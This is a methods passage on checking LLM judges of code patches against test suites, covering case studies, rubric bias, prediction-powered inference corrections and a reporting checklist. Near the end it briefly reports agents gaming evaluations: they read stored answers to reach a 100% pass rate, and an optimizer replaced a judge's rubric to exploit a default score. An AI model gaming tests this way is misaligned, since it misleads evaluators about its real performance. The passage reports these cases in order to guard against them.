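The following steps separate oracle errors, judge errors and differences of target:

1. Check that the judge and the oracle received the same output, then run both again. If the disagreement disappears, it was noise or a mix-up.
2. Find the requirement behind the disagreement, which is usually a failed test or a heavily weighted criterion that the judge marked as unmet. Write it down in one sentence.
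3. Look for that requirement in the task description, the documentation and the existing behavior of the code. If a test enforces something that none of them supports, the oracle is wrong. If a criterion does, count it as a judge error, since the rubric is part of how the judge scores.
4. If the requirement is legitimate, find out whether the patch meets it, preferably by running the code on a small example. This shows which verdict was wrong. If the patch breaks something that the tests should have covered, that is an oracle error too.
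5. If both verdicts are correct, the two have different targets. For instance, a patch may work perfectly and still lack the documentation that the rubric asks for.

Four patches that Gerek and colleagues examined show how this works in practice.

In django-16667, a form for entering dates crashed when the year was an extremely large number. Django already had a fallback for impossible dates, which returns the numbers as typed with hyphens between them. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended that fallback to cover the crash. The official fix returns "0-0-0" instead, and the tests require exactly that text, which appears nowhere in the issue. All fifteen patches failed the tests, although nine had a perfect score of 1.0. This is an oracle error, as suggested by the many systems that failed with the same sensible solution. The rubric has a similar fault, because two of its criteria require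 the old fallback, and the official fix scores only 0.773 even though it also stops the crash.

In django-14122, one defective patch passed the designated tests. It was meant to stop Django from using a table's default sort fields when grouping rows in a database query. But it removed the code that adds sort fields of any kind, so the grouping also left out fields that a programmer had explicitly chosen to sort by. The tests didn't detect this because they use only the default sort fields. The judge correctly marked the rubric's criterion about explicit sorting as unmet.

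However, that criterion is worth only 3 of the 24 points, and the patch scored 0.083. Gerek and colleagues consider three other "unmet" verdicts, worth 7 points, open to dispute. Two more criteria, worth 6 points, describe how the official fix works rather than what the task requires. Counting the three disputed criteria as met and dropping the other two would raise the score to 9/18, or 0.50, so the judge was wrong about this patch as well as the tests, though for unrelated reasons.

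A patch for astropy-8707, from a Python library for astronomy, scored 0.943 even though Python can't import the code. The patch was meant to make two functions accept raw bytes as well as text. It did that, but it also left stray code with invalid indentation in another file. The judge's input included the faulty line, but none of the criteria covered whether the files were valid Python. A parser would catch this judge error in a fraction of a second, without a test suite or any of the project's libraries.

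The last case, django-10914, is the change to the default upload permission described in the opening section. Twelve systems made the same effective change to the setting as the official fix. Four of their patches changed nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Four criteria, worth 11 of the 21 points, depend only on that setting. The judge marked all four criteria as met for five of the twelve patches and as unmet for the other seven. One misreading evidently changed several verdicts at once, so a long rubric doesn't guarantee many independent checks. This error is easy to find without an oracle by comparing the scores of patches that make the same change.

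Gerek and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show which kind of error is most common. Reviewers could estimate that from a random sample of high-scoring failures. If they read 50 and found that faulty tests caused 20 of them, the estimated share would be 40%, give or take 14 percentage points.

Evaluators should apply corrections to every system. If a test is faulty, they should repair it or drop the task for all systems, because changing the label of a single patch would favor the system that wrote it. If a criterion is faulty, they should rescore every patch for that task.

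Reviewing only the disagreements will make the judge look better than it is. Suppose the judge and the tests agree on 800 of 1,000 outputs, and reviewers find that the tests were wrong in 60 of the 200 disagreements. Correcting those labels raises agreement from 80% to 86%. But if the judge and the tests were both wrong on 40 of the outputs they agreed on, correcting those labels too would lower agreement to 82%. A random sample of the agreements is therefore worth reading as well.

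### Correct solutions that differ from the reference

A judge that compares code with a reference solution may reject a correct alternative. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, removed functions from the published code of 23 research papers and had models write them again, using the paper and the rest of the code. There were 28 tasks, with about three tests each. An LLM judge compared each new function with the original, and people rated the functions too. Two of the models passed the tests equally often:

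| Model | Passed the tests | Completely correct, LLM judge | Completely correct, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9% | 7.1% | 32.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% |

The judge approved only 2 of GPT-4.1's 28 functions, while 12 passed the tests and people approved 9. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to the judge's emphasis on similarity to the reference. Across all models, when people directly contradicted the judge, they nearly always considered the code correct. The judge also made o4-mini look much better than GPT-4.1, although with so few tasks some of that difference could be luck.

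The tests also had weaknesses. Human raters judged at least three of GPT-4.1's 12 passing functions to be not completely correct. The raters made mistakes too, often labeling unfamiliar but plausible code as logically correct even when its output was wrong.

A rubric can favor solutions that resemble the reference even when the rubric's author never saw the reference. In the patch study, passing patches that resembled the official fix averaged 0.872, compared with 0.777 for other passing patches. The difference was largest for criteria about which files to change. Evaluators can check for this problem by giving the judge several solutions that take different approaches, after confirming with tests that they all work. If only the one closest to the reference scores well, the rubric or prompt is too specific.

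### Human reviewers need a shared rubric

Settling disagreements by hand works only if the reviewers agree on what counts as correct. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. Three of them each wrote a rubric for each of five bugs, based on the bug report and the official fix, and then rated 52 patches for those bugs as valid or invalid. Every patch had already passed the test that reproduced its bug.

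When the three raters each used their own rubric, their kappa was 0.31. When two raters used the same rubric, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. When one rater used two rubrics, agreement between the verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49, so much of the disagreement must have come from the requirements rather than from how people read the code. The raters then developed a template that covers the cause of the bug, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new raters used the resulting rubrics on the same patches and reached a kappa of 0.66.

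Five bugs are a small sample, and raters who share a mistaken rubric will agree on the wrong answer. Still, it's sensible for reviewers to settle the requirements in writing before they look at any disputed patch. They also shouldn't know which verdict came from the judge and which came from the tests.

Reviewing the rubrics may also improve the judge. In a larger part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs, and developers revised 44 of them, mostly by deleting material such as needless constraints or requirements that only the official fix would meet. On 115 patches, the judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.38 with the drafts and 0.57 with the revised rubrics, and the share of valid patches it accepted rose from 66% to 93%. This comparison is biased toward the revised rubrics because the people who labeled the patches had also used them.

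Some disputes have no clear answer. The judge with revised rubrics wrongly accepted 22 patches, and the human raters had initially disagreed among themselves about 14 of these. Reviewers should be able to mark a case as unclear instead of forcing it into one of the three categories.

### When to run the oracle first

Running the tests first and judging only the patches that pass works well when a failed test nearly always means a real defect and the tests leave out something important. Both conditions seem to hold for the Google bugs. Of 1,000 generated patches, 504 passed the test that reproduced the bug, and the judge rejected 219 of these (43.5%). According to Shi and colleagues, 60.6% of the rejections were for breaking a rule in the rubric, often one about style or design. Another 26.6% were for leaving the cause of the bug in place, for example by suppressing an error report instead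 of fixing the fault. The share of bugs with at least one good patch among 20 attempts fell from 96% when patches only had to pass the test to 80% when the judge also had to accept them.

Five of the judge's rejections cited compilation errors, although all five patches had compiled and passed the test. There is no reason to have the judge reassess what an oracle has already determined. Outside a validation study, the prompt can state that the patch compiles, or the rubric can omit that criterion.

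*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends that a mechanical rejection always override a judge's approval, and never the reverse. This is a good rule for parsers and compilers, and it would have stopped the Astropy patch. It's riskier for test suites, because it would also discard the thirteen reasonable patches for django-16667. If a review finds many faulty tests behind high-scoring failures, a person should check such failures before rejecting them.

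A judge that runs after the tests removes only some of the wrong patches. Suppose 100 patches pass the tests and 80 of them are correct. Shen and colleagues found that current models accept 59% of wrong patches and reject 9% of correct ones. At those rates, the judge would accept about 73 correct patches and 12 wrong ones. This would raise the share of correct patches from 80% to 86%, but the judge would also reject about seven correct patches.

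Scoring first makes sense when tests are expensive to run. A judgment in the patch study cost about half a cent, so a team could score 50 attempts and run the tests on only the five with the highest scores. To compare how close failed attempts came to a solution, a team needs to score every patch, including the failures.

### Treating small differences as ties

After the audit of coding style described in the previous section, Faros AI set a minimum difference in average scores, below which it treats two systems as tied. It found that its judge could reliably distinguish systems whose averages differed by about 0.07, which corresponded to about ten percentage points of solve rate. The post doesn't define "reliably", and the minimum applies only to that judge and those rubrics.

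An evaluator can set a limit for another judge by taking many pairs of systems with known test results and sorting them by the gap between their judge scores. The limit is the smallest gap above which the judge's order matches the tests' order in, say, 95% of pairs. The systems should be of similar ability, since large differences would make the judge look more precise than it is. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, but these pairs share systems, so the limit is less certain than it would be with 105 independent pairs.

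A difference has to be statistically significant and also exceed this limit, because a confidence interval doesn't account for a stable preference for one system's style.

Ties also make it impossible to rank the systems in a simple order. With a limit of 0.07 and scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the first system ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first is ahead of the third. It's clearer to state which pairs the evaluation can separate than to assign ranks.

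If a decision is between two tied systems, more judge scores won't help much. Faros AI runs real tests on a small sample of tasks, estimates how much the judge overrates or underrates each system, and adjusts the average scores. On held-out data, this recovered most of the ranking accuracy lost to the style bias.

### Correcting an average with a small tested sample

A statistical method called prediction-powered inference makes this kind of adjustment and calculates how uncertain the result is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and only a few real measurements. Here the judge's scores are the predictions, and the test results, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, are the measurements:

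corrected mean = judge's mean on untested outputs − average of (judge's score − test result) on tested outputs

The term after the minus sign measures how much the judge overestimates the pass rate. In this invented example, each system has 1,000 outputs with only judge scores and another 50, chosen at random, with both judge scores and test results.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean, 1,000 untested outputs | 0.74 | 0.71 |
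| Judge's mean, 50 tested outputs | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Pass rate, the same 50 outputs | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Overestimate | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Corrected mean | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The judge scored A 0.03 higher than B, but after correction B is 0.05 higher. The order changes because the judge's scores overestimate A's pass rate by more than B's. An overestimate is not a fault in itself, since a rubric score isn't meant to be a pass rate.

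Before anyone chooses B, the corrected means need standard errors. With n tested and N untested outputs, the standard error is

√(variance of (judge's score − test result)/n + variance of judge's scores/N)

If those two quantities have standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.25, the standard error of each corrected mean is √(0.42²/50 + 0.25²/1,000), or 0.06. If the errors of the two means are independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.085. Using the same tasks for both systems might reduce that to about 0.06, but the 95% interval for B's lead would still run from −0.07 to 0.17, so the corrected scores don't show whether A or B is better. With independent errors, narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take more than 500 tested outputs per system.

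A small sample of human labels can sometimes be enough to correct a judge's bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulates an evaluation of a prompt that makes a model write more plainly. The judge favored long answers, so it scored the shorter, plainer ones 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. After a correction based on 15 human labels for each version of the prompt, the plainer answers were ahead by 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true improvement of 1.5 points. In 60 repetitions with different random data, the correction changed the verdict in this way only about 63% of the time, so it would often have missed the improvement.

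### How much the judge's scores are worth

The judge's scores make the corrected mean more precise only if they correlate with the test results. If the correlation is ρ, then n tested outputs combined with judge scores for N outputs in total are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

tested outputs without a judge. The judge accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in the test results, and only testing can reduce the uncertainty from the rest. For 100 tested outputs, the formula gives these values:

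| Correlation | 1,000 outputs in total | Unlimited outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 369 | 526 |

If judge scores have a correlation of 0.5 with test results, adding an unlimited number of them to 100 test results makes an estimate only about as precise as 133 test results would. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives an equivalent rule: the judge reduces the number of test results needed by a share of roughly ρ², where ρ is the correlation. If another 33 outputs are easy to test, testing them may be simpler than using the judge.

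The relevant correlation between judge scores and test results depends on what one is estimating. For one system's average, it is the correlation across all of that system's outputs, so a judge's ability to recognize hard tasks helps. For the difference between two systems on the same tasks, it is the correlation between the difference in their judge scores and the difference in their test results. This correlation will often be lower because task difficulty largely cancels out.

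The table assumes that the correction gives the judge's scores the best possible weight. The basic formula always gives them full weight, which can make the estimate less precise than test results alone. Suppose half of all outputs pass, and a judge that answers only yes or no is right about 75% of both passing and failing outputs. Its correlation with the tests is 0.5. The variance of the judge's verdict minus the test result is then 0.25, exactly the variance of the test results themselves, so the judge adds nothing. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing a weight λ:

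corrected mean = pass rate on tested outputs + λ × (judge's mean on untested outputs − judge's mean on tested outputs)

With λ = 1, this is the same as the basic formula, and for system A it gives 0.56 + (0.74 − 0.76) = 0.54. With λ = 0, the judge's scores have no effect. For the yes-or-no judge, the best λ is 0.5, which reduces the variance by a quarter and gives the 133 in the table.

Estimating the weight from only a few labels adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats using n labels alone only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2). This minimum is 0.28 for 15 labels and 0.10 for 100. Pass/fail results aren't normally distributed, so these values are only a rough guide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 labels per condition and sets the threshold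 for a worthwhile judge at a ρ² of about 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63).

### An alternative correction, and its limits

For judges that answer yes or no, an older method works from their error rates. If p is the share of outputs that the judge accepts, q₁ the share of passing outputs that it accepts, and q₀ the share of failing outputs that it rejects, then

pass rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

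A judge that accepts 74% of all outputs, 90% of passing ones and 55% of failing ones has q₀ = 0.45, so the estimated pass rate is 0.19/0.35, or 0.54. The small denominator magnifies errors. If the estimate of q₀ comes from only 23 failing outputs, it could easily be 0.55, which would raise the estimated pass rate to 0.64.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than the error-rate method in large samples. The error-rate method has an advantage when the tested outputs differ from the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that its version of the method remains unbiased in that case, under an assumption about the judge. The formula above needs q₀ and q₁ to stay the same, which they may not if, for instance, the new failures are harder to spot.

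Basic prediction-powered inference requires the tested outputs to be a random sample of all outputs. Outputs that reviewers read because the judge and tests disagreed are not a random sample. Neither are tasks that happen to come with working tests, since well-tested projects may also have clearer code and issues. The sample must also exclude any data used to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge will look more accurate on that data than it is elsewhere.

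The same methods apply when the measurements are human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small set of these labels to correct a judge of search results. Any errors in the labels, human or not, carry over into the corrected mean. If 5% of the test verdicts wrongly fail a correct patch, the correction will lower the estimate accordingly, so it's best to repair the tests first. The method also corrects only averages, so a patch with a misleading score of 0.943 keeps that score.

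### When to validate again

An agreement figure applies to the judge, prompt, rubric method, systems and tasks that produced it, and a change to any of them is a reason to measure agreement again. A new reasoning setting can shift the scores, as it did in the patch study. Faros AI repeats its audit whenever it changes the judge, the prompt, the scoring method or the model that writes the rubrics.

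A fixed set of outputs with known test results makes it fairly easy to recheck the judge. After a change to the judge, evaluators can score the set again and compare the within-task AUROC and the average scores of passing and failing outputs with the old values. The provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the check is worth repeating occasionally even when nothing seems to have changed. When the judge scores a new system, the set needs outputs from that system, because the old outputs don't show how the judge reacts to its style.

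New tasks can expose faults that the old ones could not. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulated how a lender processes loan applications. It reproduced the recorded history perfectly and passed its platform's check. Every applicant in the records had taken exactly one day to complete a form, and the program assumed one day for everyone. When the researchers tested what would happen if one applicant finished in a second, the program's result was a day late. Their checking tool therefore repeats its tests whenever the records or the rules change. Similarly, a judge validated on seven-line bug fixes needs to be validated again before it scores large new features.

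Validation matters even more once people or programs start optimizing for the judge's scores. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best-scoring of 16 random attempts will beat the average score by about 0.25, but its true quality will be only about 0.125 higher. The other half of the apparent gain is error, because picking the highest score also favors attempts that the judge overrates. Training a system on the scores, or rewriting prompts to raise them, can inflate scores further by producing new kinds of overrated output that an earlier validation set would not contain.

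The same can happen when the judge itself is being optimized. In Wahi's system, an optimizer replaced a code-quality judge's rubric with a placeholder. The scoring script recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 whenever it couldn't read the judge's reply, and the average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

An unreadable reply should count as a failure, not as an average score. Agents can game tests too. Wahi found agents that reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers when their true rate was 68%. One of Wahi's remedies is to include a few tasks that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score indicates cheating. The most useful way to protect a judge is to keep a set of tested outputs that the optimizer never has access to, and to refresh it with outputs from the latest version of the system. If judge scores keep rising while the pass rate on that set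 stays flat, the optimizer is exploiting the judge's errors.

### What to report

Readers need the following to interpret a comparison between a judge and an oracle:

- the judge's exact model version, settings and prompt, and how the rubrics were written
- the oracle, its known faults, and any tasks removed because of them
- the number of tasks, systems and outputs, including missing scores and tasks where every output got the same verdict
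- within-task and system-level agreement as separate figures, with intervals and the range of pass rates
- how much scores change when the judge runs again and when the rubric is rewritten
- average scores for each system's passing and failing outputs
- how many disagreements people reviewed, how they chose them, and what caused them
- the tie limit, and for corrected averages the number of tested outputs, how they were sampled, and the standard errors
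- whether anyone had tuned the judge or the systems on the same tasks
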